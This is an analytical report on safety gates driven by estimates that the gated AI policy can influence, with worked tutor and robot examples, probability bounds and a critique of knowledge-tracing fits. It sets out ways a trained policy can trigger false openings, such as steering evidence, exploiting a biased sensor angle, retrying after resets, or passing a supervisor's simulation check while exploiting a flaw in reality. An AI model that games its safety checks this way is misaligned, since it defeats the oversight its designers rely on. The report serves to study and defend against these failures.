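# Safety constraints that depend on estimators the constrained policy can influence

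## What does it mean to let an estimate decide what an AI system may do?

An intelligent tutoring system is a program that chooses lessons and exercises for a student and adjusts its choices as the student answers. Some designs restrict what the program may present, for example by keeping calculus locked until the student knows algebra. Nobody can directly observe whether a student knows algebra, so the lock depends on a mastery estimate, which is the probability that the student has the skill, computed from their answers so far. Olukola and Rahimi (2026) build a tutor on this rule in *MC-CPO*. The tutor may present a topic once the estimate for every prerequisite reaches a threshold.

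The program that the rule restricts also picks the exercises whose answers determine the estimate. If the tutor's training rewards calculus lessons, the tutor can reach them by teaching algebra or by raising the estimate in some other way. Similarly, a robot that may move only once a model rates its path as safe can influence that rating if it also decides where to point its camera.

### Terms and symbols

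A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which a system chooses its actions. The hidden state is a fact that matters for safety but that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a student knows algebra. An estimator is a model that turns observations into a number that represents the hidden state. A gate permits an action only when that number passes a threshold. A false opening is when the gate permits an action even though the hidden state does not meet the requirement.

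In symbols, let s(t) be the hidden state at time t and G the set of hidden states that meet the requirement. Let h(t) be the history, meaning every action and every observation up to time t. The estimator computes b(t) from h(t), and the gate permits action a at time t only if

b(t) ≥ θ,

where θ is the threshold. A false opening is a moment at which b(t) ≥ θ while s(t) lies outside G. The policy's own actions are part of h(t), which is how its behaviour gets into the estimate.

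Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, work out a version for machines that perceive through a neural network, such as an aircraft that taxis by camera. The controller keeps a belief, which assigns each possible state a probability given the history. After each action it shifts the belief to allow for what the action did to the state, multiplies each state's probability by the chance of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. To check a proposed action, it adds up the belief over all states in which the action would be safe and compares the sum with a threshold. (Their full method requires the sum to pass for a whole range of beliefs, because finite data leave the observation probabilities uncertain.)

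The estimator's evidence model is its assumption about how likely each observation is in each hidden state. For a tutor, this is largely the probability that a student without the skill answers correctly (guess) and the probability that a student with the skill answers incorrectly (slip). An estimator is misspecified when its assumptions differ from the process that produced the data.

False openings can occur even when the system is working as designed. An estimator is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives probability p, a share p are true. With a calibrated estimator and a gate set at 0.95, up to one in twenty openings will be false, and the designer accepted that rate by choosing the threshold. The worry is that the policy's behaviour could push the rate higher.

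### Reinforcement learning and three kinds of constraint

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. In the standard model, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out, the policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. The environment answers every action with a new state and a number, the reward. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

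J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Training changes the policy to increase J(π). J(π) depends only on the total return, so two policies that earn the same return by different means score equally well.

One way to add a safety constraint is to limit expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour alongside the reward, and the task is to maximise expected reward J(π) while keeping the expected total cost J_c(π) at or below a budget d. Many algorithms subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple when the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget. The budget limits only the average cost, so in a small example in *ProSh* (2025) with a budget of 0.5, the best policy within the budget takes a risky action half the time. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding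 with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, consider such guarantees unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses.

A mask removes individual forbidden actions before the policy chooses, so their probability is exactly zero. A filter, which much of the literature calls a shield, lets the policy propose any action, checks the proposal and overrides it if it fails. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) separates filters that substitute some other safe action from filters that pick the safe action closest to the proposal. In Goodall and Belardinelli's design, the filter hands control to a simpler, trusted controller until the system is back in a region known to be safe.

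A gate, whether a mask or a filter, is stricter than a cost budget only with respect to the estimate it uses. The hard guarantees that Krasowski and colleagues survey assume that the system can observe the state and that the safety check never passes an unsafe action, although it may reject safe ones. Neither assumption holds for a gate that uses an estimate. Such a gate guarantees only that the system never takes the gated action while the estimate b(t) is below the threshold θ. How much this implies about s(t) depends on how the policy raised the estimate above the threshold.

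### Four ways to open a gate

The designer expected the system to change the estimate in only one way, by changing the hidden state. The tutor teaches algebra, the student learns it, the answers improve, and the estimate changes as a result.

A policy can also change the evidence that reaches the estimator. A tutor might choose exercises that students get right whether or not they know algebra, or give hints that amount to the answer. Scarbro and Mangal's model excludes this possibility by assuming that a new policy can change which states the system reaches, but not the probability of each observation in a given state. That assumption is reasonable for a camera bolted to an aircraft, but much less so for a tutor, because the tutor decides what to ask.

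A policy can get past the constraint without influencing the estimate, by waiting for the estimator to err. Every imperfect estimator sometimes overrates the hidden state, and a system that takes the gated action whenever it is available will also take it then. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses this case for language models. A model writes N candidate answers, a learned safety model rejects those that score below a threshold, and a learned reward model picks the answer it scores highest from the rest. Safety hacking is the paper's term for a final answer that passes the learned check but breaks the true safety criterion, which is a false opening in this report's terms.

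Selection can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is unsafe, passes the safety check and outscores every safe candidate. The chance of at least one such candidate among N is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. In a toy simulation with 1% unsafe-but-accepted candidates, whose reward scores were much noisier than those of the safe ones, the system returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. Choosing randomly among the accepted candidates kept the rate near its starting level, so the increase came from ranking them by reward.

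With real language models the effect was smaller, and its direction depended on the reward model. On 714 adversarial prompts, with a second classifier used as ground truth, the error rate under one reward model rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Under another reward model it fell to 6.8%, with the same candidates and the same safety check. A safety check's error rate in ordinary use therefore predicts little about its error rate under selection, which also depends on whether the reward model favours the errors. Wachi and colleagues drew their candidates independently and did not test a policy that could steer towards the errors, which might have a higher error rate.

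Finally, the policy can change the estimator itself if the operators retrain it on data from the running system. The next version of the estimator then learns to recognise a competent student from answers that the tutor's lessons produced. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data that an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour cause. Its example is a recommendation system that operators judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system's recommendations change the population of users whose clicks it has to predict.

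### Why training would favour the cheapest way

The value of opening the gate is the best expected return with the gated actions minus the best expected return without them. Each way of opening it also involves losses, mostly of time and forgone reward. Training moves the policy towards whichever way leaves the most value after these losses.

In an invented example, a tutor has twenty lessons left with a student and earns 1 point for each algebra lesson and 3 for each calculus lesson. If the gate never opens, it earns 20 points. If it teaches algebra properly, which takes ten lessons, it earns 10 + 30 = 40, twice as much. If it instead pushes the estimate over the threshold with four lessons of very easy exercises, it earns 4 + 48 = 52, or 12 more than by teaching algebra properly.

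The example depends on a calculus lesson earning 3 points even when the student cannot follow it. If a lost student's lesson earned only half a point, taking the shortcut would earn 4 + 8 = 12 points, less than leaving the gate shut. A false opening is attractive only if the gated action is rewarded even when the requirement is unmet. This is often true of rewards for engagement or task completion, and would be much less true of a reward that tracked what the student learned.

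*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a causal test for such incentives. An agent can gain from controlling a variable only if a causal path leads from that variable to the agent's reward. A mastery estimate that only appears in a teacher's report has no such path. When a gate uses the estimate to decide which actions are permitted, a path runs from the estimate through those actions to the reward, so the gate gives the agent a reason to change the estimate.

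None of this requires the system to aim to deceive anyone or to represent the gate. Random variation produces the behaviour, and training makes it more likely if high reward follows. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reported an early case in which an agent was learning a video game while a learned filter screened its actions. Through random exploration, the agent found situations that the filter misjudged, and then exploited them.

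The argument does not hold equally for every training method. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied learners whose chosen actions may be blocked or replaced. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt to the restriction and can learn to avoid triggering it or to steer towards situations where it limits them less. Standard Q-learning values each action as if the best next action will always be available. It therefore converges to the policy that would be best without any restriction, and has no incentive to get around one.

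One of their experiments includes something close to a gate. An agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and in either it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a heavy penalty. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that did the task properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning produced a policy that exploited the flaw in both, which the supervisor stopped.

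The Q-learning result offers little reassurance, because it depends on the learner calculating as if the restriction were absent. A learner that receives the estimate as an input and compares only the permitted actions is solving the restricted problem, so it assigns a value to the gate being open, as it does to any other state. A tutor with a mask would naturally work this way.

### How this differs from reward hacking

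*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent collecting reward through a gap in how the designer wrote the reward function, without doing the task. For example, a language model may learn to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. In reward hacking the faulty measure is the objective, whereas a faulty measure used as a gate decides what the policy is permitted to do, and the policy has no reason to raise it past the threshold.

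The remedies therefore differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses the reverse of the gate problem. It assumes that any safety constraints are well specified but the reward is unreliable, and notes that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still hack its reward. Repairing the reward this way does not make a gate's estimator any harder to influence. A third related problem is the exploitation of a learned world model, which a system uses to predict the results of its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls such a model exploitable when it ranks one policy above another but the second does better in the real environment. That error distorts the comparison between policies, whereas a gate's error changes which actions are available to compare.

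In practice the failures can occur together. In the tutor example with invented numbers, the tutor could influence the estimate, and its reward also favored lessons the student could not follow. A reward that accounted for all the harm of a false opening would remove the incentive to cause one, but a designer who had such a reward would hardly need the gate. Designers add gates where they do not trust the reward to capture the harm, which is also where a false opening is most likely to increase the reward.

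## When can a policy raise an estimate without changing the state?

Suppose a robot waits outside a corridor that is clear one time in five. It may enter once the estimated probability that the corridor is clear reaches 0.95, and until then it can only scan. A scan returns "clear" two-thirds of the time if the corridor is clear and one-third of the time if it is blocked. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to calculate exactly what the robot's policy can achieve. Scanning does not move obstacles, so it can help the policy only by changing the estimate.

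### If the estimator makes no mistakes

In the best case for the designer, the estimator has the right evidence model, accounts for every action, and starts from the right prior m, the probability that the requirement is met before any evidence arrives (here 0.2). It then applies Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds are the probability that the corridor is clear divided by the probability that it is blocked, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Each observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the requirement is met divided by its probability if not. Here a "clear" reading doubles the odds and a "blocked" reading halves them.

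The policy decides which scans to make and when to stop, and one might expect this to bias the result. It doesn't. The probability of a whole history h, given the hidden state s and the policy π, is

P(h | s, π) = Π π(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) × Π P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, s),

where aᵢ and oᵢ are the i-th action and observation. The first product is the policy's contribution. If the policy has access only to the history, that product is the same for a clear corridor as for a blocked one, and it cancels when the estimator divides one probability by the other. The estimator therefore gives the correct probability, and stays calibrated, whichever policy produced the history.

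*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) gives essentially this proof for an experimenter who looks at the data so far before deciding whether to collect more. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes 40,000 experiments simulated by Jeffrey Rouder, each of which ran until the odds reached ten to one for either hypothesis or the sample size reached 25. The calculated odds still matched the observed ones, as the proof predicts.

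The expected next estimate also equals the present one, as long as the state does not change:

E[ b(t+1) | h(t) ] = b(t).

At an estimate of 0.2, the next scan reads "clear" with probability 0.4, which raises the estimate to 1/3, and "blocked" with probability 0.6, which lowers it to 1/9. The average is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.2, the same as the starting estimate. This property makes the estimate a martingale, like a gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets. If the policy can change the state, as a tutor can, the expected estimate rises after a lesson by the probability that the lesson taught the skill. With a perfect estimator, a policy can therefore raise the estimate on average only by changing the state being measured.

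### The ceiling on openings

A policy that cannot raise the average estimate can still influence how the estimates spread around that average, and a gate responds only to those above the threshold. Let q be the probability that the gate ever opens, and suppose the policy stops scanning when it does. The average final estimate is still m. Cases in which the gate opened contribute at least θ each and the others at least zero, so qθ cannot exceed m:

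P(gate opens) ≤ m/θ.

By calibration, at most a share 1 − θ of openings are false, which gives

P(false opening) ≤ (1 − θ)m/θ.

With m = 0.2 and θ = 0.95, the gate opens for at most about 21% of corridors and opens falsely for at most about 1.05%, no matter how much the policy is trained.

The robot can get fairly close to this limit by scanning until the gate opens. The threshold of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds must grow from 1/4 to 19, a factor of 76. Six doublings give 64 and seven give 128, so the gate opens when "clear" readings outnumber "blocked" readings by seven. A robot that keeps scanning until then enters every clear corridor, after 21 scans on average, and one blocked corridor in 128. If the estimate were checked only once, after exactly 20 scans, the robot would enter only about one blocked corridor in 1,100. Letting the robot choose when to stop scanning therefore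 multiplies the false openings by almost nine, while keeping their rate below the limit.

To reach the ceiling exactly, a policy has to design its evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this as a game between a sender, who chooses what to investigate, and a rational receiver, who acts on the result. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, so the judge would convict 30% if the investigation always found the truth. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation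 but still has no better option than to convict.

The 60% is m/θ, with m = 0.3 and θ = 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule restricts the sender only by requiring beliefs to average to the prior. Within that limit, the best design for opening a gate leaves the estimate exactly at the threshold when the gate opens and at zero when it stays shut. (*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the geometric technique behind the theorem to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games.) To achieve this, the robot would need a scan that reads "clear" for every clear corridor and for one in 76 blocked corridors.

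When the threshold is high, a policy has little to gain from this. The prosecutor's design doubled the conviction rate, whereas the robot's best possible scan would open the gate for 21% of corridors, compared with 20% for a perfect scan. The result assumes that the sender cannot hide or distort an outcome once it is known. It does not cover a policy that can delete bad readings from the log before the estimator processes them, because the estimator would then have the wrong model of how its data arose.

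### A policy with information the estimator lacks

The policy's contribution cancelled because the policy had access only to the history. Suppose the robot also has a microphone whose signal reveals whether the corridor is blocked but does not reach the estimator. If the policy scanned only blocked corridors, every opening would be false, even though the estimate would be 0.97 each time. Hendriksen and colleagues' proof rules this out by requiring that, given the data, the decision to stop does not depend on which hypothesis is true.

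Drug approval offers a more realistic example than a policy that learns to scan only blocked corridors. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a regulator approves drugs based on trial results, and companies decide whether to pay for a trial based partly on what they privately know about the drug. The share of approved drugs that do not work therefore depends on which companies apply, and the regulator cannot determine it from the trial's error rate.

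However, private information of this kind does not increase the number of false openings beyond the ceiling. In a blocked corridor, the accumulated likelihood ratio starts at 1, and each scan multiplies it by 2 with probability 1/3 or by 1/2 with probability 2/3, so the average factor is exactly 1. The same is true of any observation under a correct evidence model. If each possible outcome has probability p₁ when the requirement is met and p₀ when it is not, the average factor in an unqualified case is Σ p₀ × (p₁/p₀) = Σ p₁ = 1.

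The likelihood ratio in an unqualified case therefore behaves like wealth in fair bets. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a process, if it starts at 1 and cannot go negative, ever reaches K with probability at most 1/K. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts this in gambling terms: the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. For a gate, the required factor is

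K = θ(1 − m) / ((1 − θ)m),

which is 76 here. A blocked corridor passes with probability at most 1/76, and blocked corridors are 80% of the total, so at most 1.05% of all corridors pass falsely. That is the same ceiling as before, now without any assumption about why the policy chose each scan. The real rate is usually lower, because *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) notes that the bound is exact only if the ratio never jumps past K. The persistent robot's ratio jumps from 64 to 128, which is why it passes one blocked corridor in 128 and not one in 76.

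*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality does not by itself permit changing the experiment halfway through. The inequality applies to a robot that switches between kinds of scan only because the estimator evaluates each reading with the probabilities for the scan the robot actually made.

The bound also covers only one attempt per case. If the policy can reset the estimator to its prior and try again, each attempt on a blocked corridor has a new chance of up to 1/76 of passing, and the chance that at least one of 76 attempts passes is up to 63%. The bound can deter repeated attempts only if each one carries a penalty. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes contracts in which the agent pays to enter before it generates any data. At a pass rate of 1/76, a company with a worthless drug still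 profits on average if approval is worth more than 76 times the cost of a trial.

A policy can distort the estimate more by using information about the noise than by using information about the state. Suppose glare on the lens makes the next reading "clear" whatever is in the corridor, and the policy can detect the glare but the estimator has no record of it. A policy that scans only when there is glare doubles the estimated odds that the corridor is clear with every scan, and opens the gate after seven scans. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) studies the general problem that evidence valid relative to one set of information can become invalid when the decision to stop uses additional information.

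A wrong prior mainly affects the share of openings that are false. If only 5% of corridors were clear and the estimator still used 20%, a scan designed to reach the ceiling would pass all the clear corridors and one in 76 of the rest. Those wrongly passed would make up 1.25% of all corridors, so one opening in five would be false, when the designer had allowed for one in twenty. A policy that chooses which corridors to approach can cause this error by changing the mix of cases that reach the gate.

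### A wrong evidence model

Ville's inequality fails if the estimator is wrong about how likely each reading is in an unqualified case, because the average factor is then no longer 1. To follow what happens, it helps to take logarithms, so that the evidence adds up. Write p̂₁ and p̂₀ for the probabilities that the estimator assigns to an observation when the requirement is and is not met, and p for its true probability in the case at hand. An observation o after action a adds log(p̂₁(o|a)/p̂₀(o|a)) to the log-odds. The average amount added is the drift:

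d(a) = Σ p(o|a) log[ p̂₁(o|a) / p̂₀(o|a) ] = D(p ‖ p̂₀) − D(p ‖ p̂₁).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly an assumed distribution fits the true one and is zero when they match. With a correct model, p equals p̂₀ in an unqualified case, so the drift is −D(p ‖ p̂₁). This is never positive, so the evidence tends to lower the estimate. If the observations fit the estimator's description of a qualified case better than that of an unqualified one, the drift is positive. The log-odds then grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations, and the estimate eventually passes any threshold below 1.

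Suppose the estimator goes on assuming that a blocked corridor reads "clear" one time in three, but the true rate is higher.

| True rate of "clear" readings in a blocked corridor | Drift per scan | Chance that the gate ever opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (as assumed) | −0.23 | 0.8% |
| 0.40 | −0.14 | 5.9% |
| 0.45 | −0.07 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 100%, but the average wait is infinite |
| 0.60 | +0.14 | 100%, after 35 scans on average |

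A stricter threshold delays a policy with positive drift but doesn't stop it. At θ = 0.99, the robot in the last row needs nine more "clear" than "blocked" readings, which takes 45 scans on average. In the rows above it, false openings multiply well before the drift changes sign. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) shows the same sensitivity in general. In the worst case, the rate at which a test's errors decline with more data drops by an amount proportional to the square root of the distance between the assumed and true distributions. Making a small mismatch 100 times smaller therefore makes that drop only about 10 times smaller.

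More data does not correct this kind of error, because Bayes' rule only compares the models that the estimator can represent. If the estimator is free to adjust its parameters, it settles on the best fit among those models. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) analyses this for people who learn from the results of their own actions, and in its framework the best fit depends on the actions taken. A policy that chooses the actions therefore influences which wrong model the estimator settles on. The same problem arises when operators retrain an estimator on the policy's data.

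### Random error and selected error

The drift d(a) depends on the action, which the policy picks. Suppose the robot can scan from ten angles. The evidence model is right for nine of them, but from the tenth a pillar hides most obstacles, and a blocked corridor reads "clear" 60% of the time. A robot that picks its angle at random gets "clear" readings in a blocked corridor 36% of the time instead of 33%, and passes about 1.8% of blocked corridors, while a robot that always uses the tenth angle passes all of them.

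Both robots use the same estimator with the same flaw. An engineer who tested it from random angles would need thousands of scans to detect the flaw, and would correctly conclude that the average error was small. Random use averages the errors over all angles, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. But a policy trained to enter corridors ends up using whichever angle gives the largest error in its favour, so that error matters more than the average. Wachi and colleagues' toy simulation shows an extreme case of the same effect, in which ranking candidates by reward made a rare error almost certain.

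Selection can also work through timing alone. De Heide and Grünwald repeated Rouder's simulations with priors that statisticians use for convenience, which need not match the process producing the data. When they simulated data from fixed parameter values, calibration was somewhat off at a fixed sample size and much further off when the experimenter could choose when to stop. With the right prior and model, this choice had not harmed calibration. The policy's freedom therefore matters most where the estimator is already wrong, and a calibration check on data from one policy is weak evidence of how the estimator will perform under another.

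### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives formal definitions for a closely related problem. An agent learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it, so it can gain by influencing what it learns. The paper defines a learning process as a rule ρ that assigns each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) after a complete history h. The prior ξ gives the probability of each possible environment μ.

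A process is unriggable for ξ if, from any point in any history, the expected final result is the same whichever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable. In symbols, if e(h) is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions after a complete history h, the process is unriggable when

Σ P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h)

does not depend on π, for every partial history h′. A process is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger condition, if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments so that

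P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over environments. The right reward function is then a fact about the environment, and the agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in.

The definitions apply to a gate if the estimate replaces the reward probabilities. An estimate is unriggable if no policy can change its expected final value, and uninfluenceable if it is always the probability of some fact that the policy cannot affect. The perfect estimator of the corridor meets both conditions.

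In Armstrong and colleagues' running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer decides the child's career. Banking pays better. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent cannot change the answer. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable, because the choice of parent can change the answer but not the odds.

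Suppose a tutor can swap two students' answer sheets before the estimator processes them, and nothing distinguishes the students beforehand. Each student's expected estimate stays the same, so the process is unriggable. But each estimate now describes the other student, so a gate that opens at 0.95 may admit someone whose chance of knowing algebra is still 0.2. Checking that a policy leaves the average estimate unchanged would not reveal this error.

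Whether a process is riggable also depends on ξ. If ξ is the estimator's own model of the world, an estimator that follows Bayes' rule is unriggable, however wrong the model is. If ξ is the process that actually produces the readings, the robot with the tenth angle can raise the estimate for a blocked corridor towards 1. The fault therefore does not show up in the estimator's own calculations.

The paper's experiments, in a grid of twelve squares, show what agents learn to do when they can influence the process. In one setting the mother was certain to say "banker", but the trained agent still went to ask her before collecting the money, because it could count the reward only after hearing her answer. It earned 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. In another setting both parents would have said "doctor". The agent avoided asking either of them and took the money, for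 a nominal reward of 4.9 but a reward of −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. A policy behind a gate has similar reasons to collect evidence whose result it can predict, and to avoid further evidence once the gate is open.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent pursues the reward function that the process would have produced under a fixed default policy, whatever the agent actually does. In a third setting, the parents' answers were independent and only the mother's counted as correct. The ordinary agent asked the father, who stood closer, and earned 2.45 on average by the correct standard, while the agent using the counterfactual rule asked the mother and earned 5.0. Armstrong and colleagues caution that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

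### Manipulation on a budget

Influence is often limited, because using it lowers the policy's reward or because the designer restricts it. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) works out how much a limit helps in a game between a leader and a follower. The leader sets incentives that depend on the follower's type, a number only the follower knows, and estimates it from noisy observations of the follower's actions. The follower knows how the leader computes the estimate, would benefit from a different one, and can distort its actions, though the distortion itself lowers its payoff. A budget C_T limits the expected sum of the squared distortions over T rounds.

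Güçlü and colleagues measure the leader's regret, which is the total loss compared with knowing the type from the start. For the best possible estimation rule, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to

max{ log T, min{C_T, T} }.

The log T term comes from noise alone. After t honest observations the squared error is about 1/t, and these errors sum to roughly log T, or about 14 for a million rounds. Manipulation can add loss in proportion to its budget, up to a constant loss in every round. The average loss per round still shrinks to zero if the budget grows more slowly than T, but if it grows as fast as T, no estimation rule in the class studied prevents a lasting loss. The proof relies on the follower's incentive to imitate. If the leader could accurately tell two similar types apart, a follower of one type would gain by acting like the other. A simple running average achieves the best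 possible rate, and the leader can use it without knowing the budget.

Manipulation can even help a leader whose estimator is biased. In one example, the leader's estimate averaged 46% of the true value, and the follower wanted it higher. With a very small manipulation budget, the follower moved the estimate towards the truth and reduced the leader's regret by about 0.3%, but a budget about thirty times larger increased regret by about 6%.

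The result is less reassuring for gates than for estimates in general. The leader's losses build up gradually, so a brief distortion hardly matters over a long game, but one brief distortion can open a gate, and what follows may be irreversible. In the corridor, seven falsified "clear" readings at the start are enough to open the gate, even if the robot makes many thousands of unfalsified scans elsewhere.

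## What do guess and slip parameters do, and how do they go wrong?

Developers fit the guess and slip probabilities in a tutor's evidence model to records of past answers, because measuring them directly would require knowing which students have the skill. The fit can go wrong in several ways, and in the worst case the estimator treats wrong answers as evidence that a student has the skill.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

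The standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1995 and which tutoring systems still use. It handles each skill separately and assumes that a student either has the skill or does not. It has four parameters:

- L₀, the probability that a student has the skill before the first exercise
- T, the probability that a student without the skill learns it from one exercise
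- G, the probability of a correct guess
- S, the probability of a slip

Let L be the current mastery estimate. After each answer, the model first applies Bayes' rule:

after a right answer, L′ = L(1 − S) / [ L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G ]

after a wrong answer, L′ = LS / [ LS + (1 − L)(1 − G) ]

In terms of odds, a right answer multiplies them by (1 − S)/G and a wrong answer by S/(1 − G). The model then allows for the chance that the exercise taught the skill:

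new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T.

*Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) gives an example with L₀ = 0.36, T = 0.1, G = 0.3 and S = 0.05. A right answer to the first exercise raises the estimate from 0.36 to 0.64, and the learning step raises it to 0.68. Two more right answers take it to 0.88 and then 0.96, so a gate at 0.95, the usual mastery threshold, opens after three right answers. A wrong first answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.04, and the learning step would then have raised it to 0.13.

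The learning step adds credit after every exercise, whatever the answer. Van de Sande worked out where this leaves a student whose answers are all the same. Repeated right answers drive the estimate to 1, but repeated wrong answers drive it to

(1 − G)T / (1 − G − S),

which is 0.108 in the example. A student who has failed a hundred exercises in a row still has an estimate of about one in nine.

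The learning step always leaves the estimate at T or higher. That floor does no harm when T is small, but if T is at or above the gate's threshold, one exercise opens the gate even if the student gets it wrong. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, found such values of T when they looked back at earlier fits for a program that listens to children read aloud and treats each English word as a skill. For about 10% of the words, T was high enough that a child would count as having mastered the word after seeing it once. For another 10%, no amount of practice would have been enough.

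### Different parameters, the same average curve

Beck and Chang were mainly concerned that very different parameters can predict the same performance. They gave three hypothetical parameter sets, all with T = 0.1 and S = 0.05. The first two columns below are theirs, and the other three follow from the equations above.

| L₀ | G | Students who get the first exercise right | Estimate after a right first answer | Chance that the second answer is then right too |
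|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | 53% | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 0.68 | 74% |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.12 | 58% |

In the first row, half the class gets the first exercise right because half the class has the skill. In the last row, almost nobody has it, and half the class guesses correctly. The three sets also predict the same average score on every later exercise, but students would pass a gate at different points depending on the set used. Beck and Chang calculate that students need 24 exercises to reach mastery under the first set and 32 under the last.

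Van de Sande explains the coincidence. Averaged over many students, the share of right answers after j exercises is

1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)ʲ.

Guess and the starting estimate affect the curve only through the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀), which is about 0.42 in all three rows. A lower starting estimate can therefore offset a higher guess rate and leave the curve unchanged. Corbett and Anderson fitted their model to average curves, and that method cannot distinguish the rows, however many students are included.

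The table's last column shows how a student's answers are related, which the average curve leaves out. If nobody guesses, a student who gets the first exercise right will almost certainly get the second right, whereas if most right answers are guesses, a right first answer is only weak evidence that the second will be right. Individual sequences of answers can therefore distinguish between sets of parameters that produce the same average curve. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, used an existing theorem to show that the full model is identifiable under mild conditions, meaning that only one set of parameters produces a given distribution of sequences. Van de Sande reached a similar conclusion from the update equations, and recommends choosing the parameters that make the individual sequences most probable.

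Beck and Chang had already fitted their own data this way, and still got absurd results. The data came from 360 children, who had read about 1.95 million words. Under the fitted model, a child would need 302 exposures to master "bought", 5,306 to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist", three words chosen to represent different amounts of data. Beck and Chang then added priors, which are initial assumptions about plausible parameter values that act like a few extra observations. The numbers fell to 24, 16 and 15.

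The priors barely improved the model's predictions of new students' answers, raising the chance that it ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one from 0.614 to 0.620. Two estimators can predict answers almost equally well while one requires a thousand times more practice than the other, so predictive accuracy is a poor test of an estimator that controls a gate. The more plausible learning rates came partly from the priors themselves, but they also had some independent support. Children should know common words better than rare ones, and word frequency explained 16% of the variation in L₀ with the priors but only 1% without them, even though the priors were the same for every word.

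### The best fit of a wrong model

Doroudi and Brunskill see the real problem as semantic model degeneracy, where a fitted model's parameters contradict their intended meaning. This can happen when students do not learn in the way the model assumes. The estimator is then misspecified, and the best-fitting parameters are those that best compensate for the mismatch.

*Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) describes a simulation of 200 students who did 20 exercises each. The students improved gradually, with each exercise making right answers slightly more likely, so there was no single moment at which they acquired the skill. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted Bayesian knowledge tracing to the answers. The model has only two states, so it could best approximate a half-competent student as one who had the skill but slipped often. The fitted slip probabilities were between 0.41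 and 0.45. When the fitted models were then used as a mastery gate, they passed students who were getting only 45% to 60% of exercises right.

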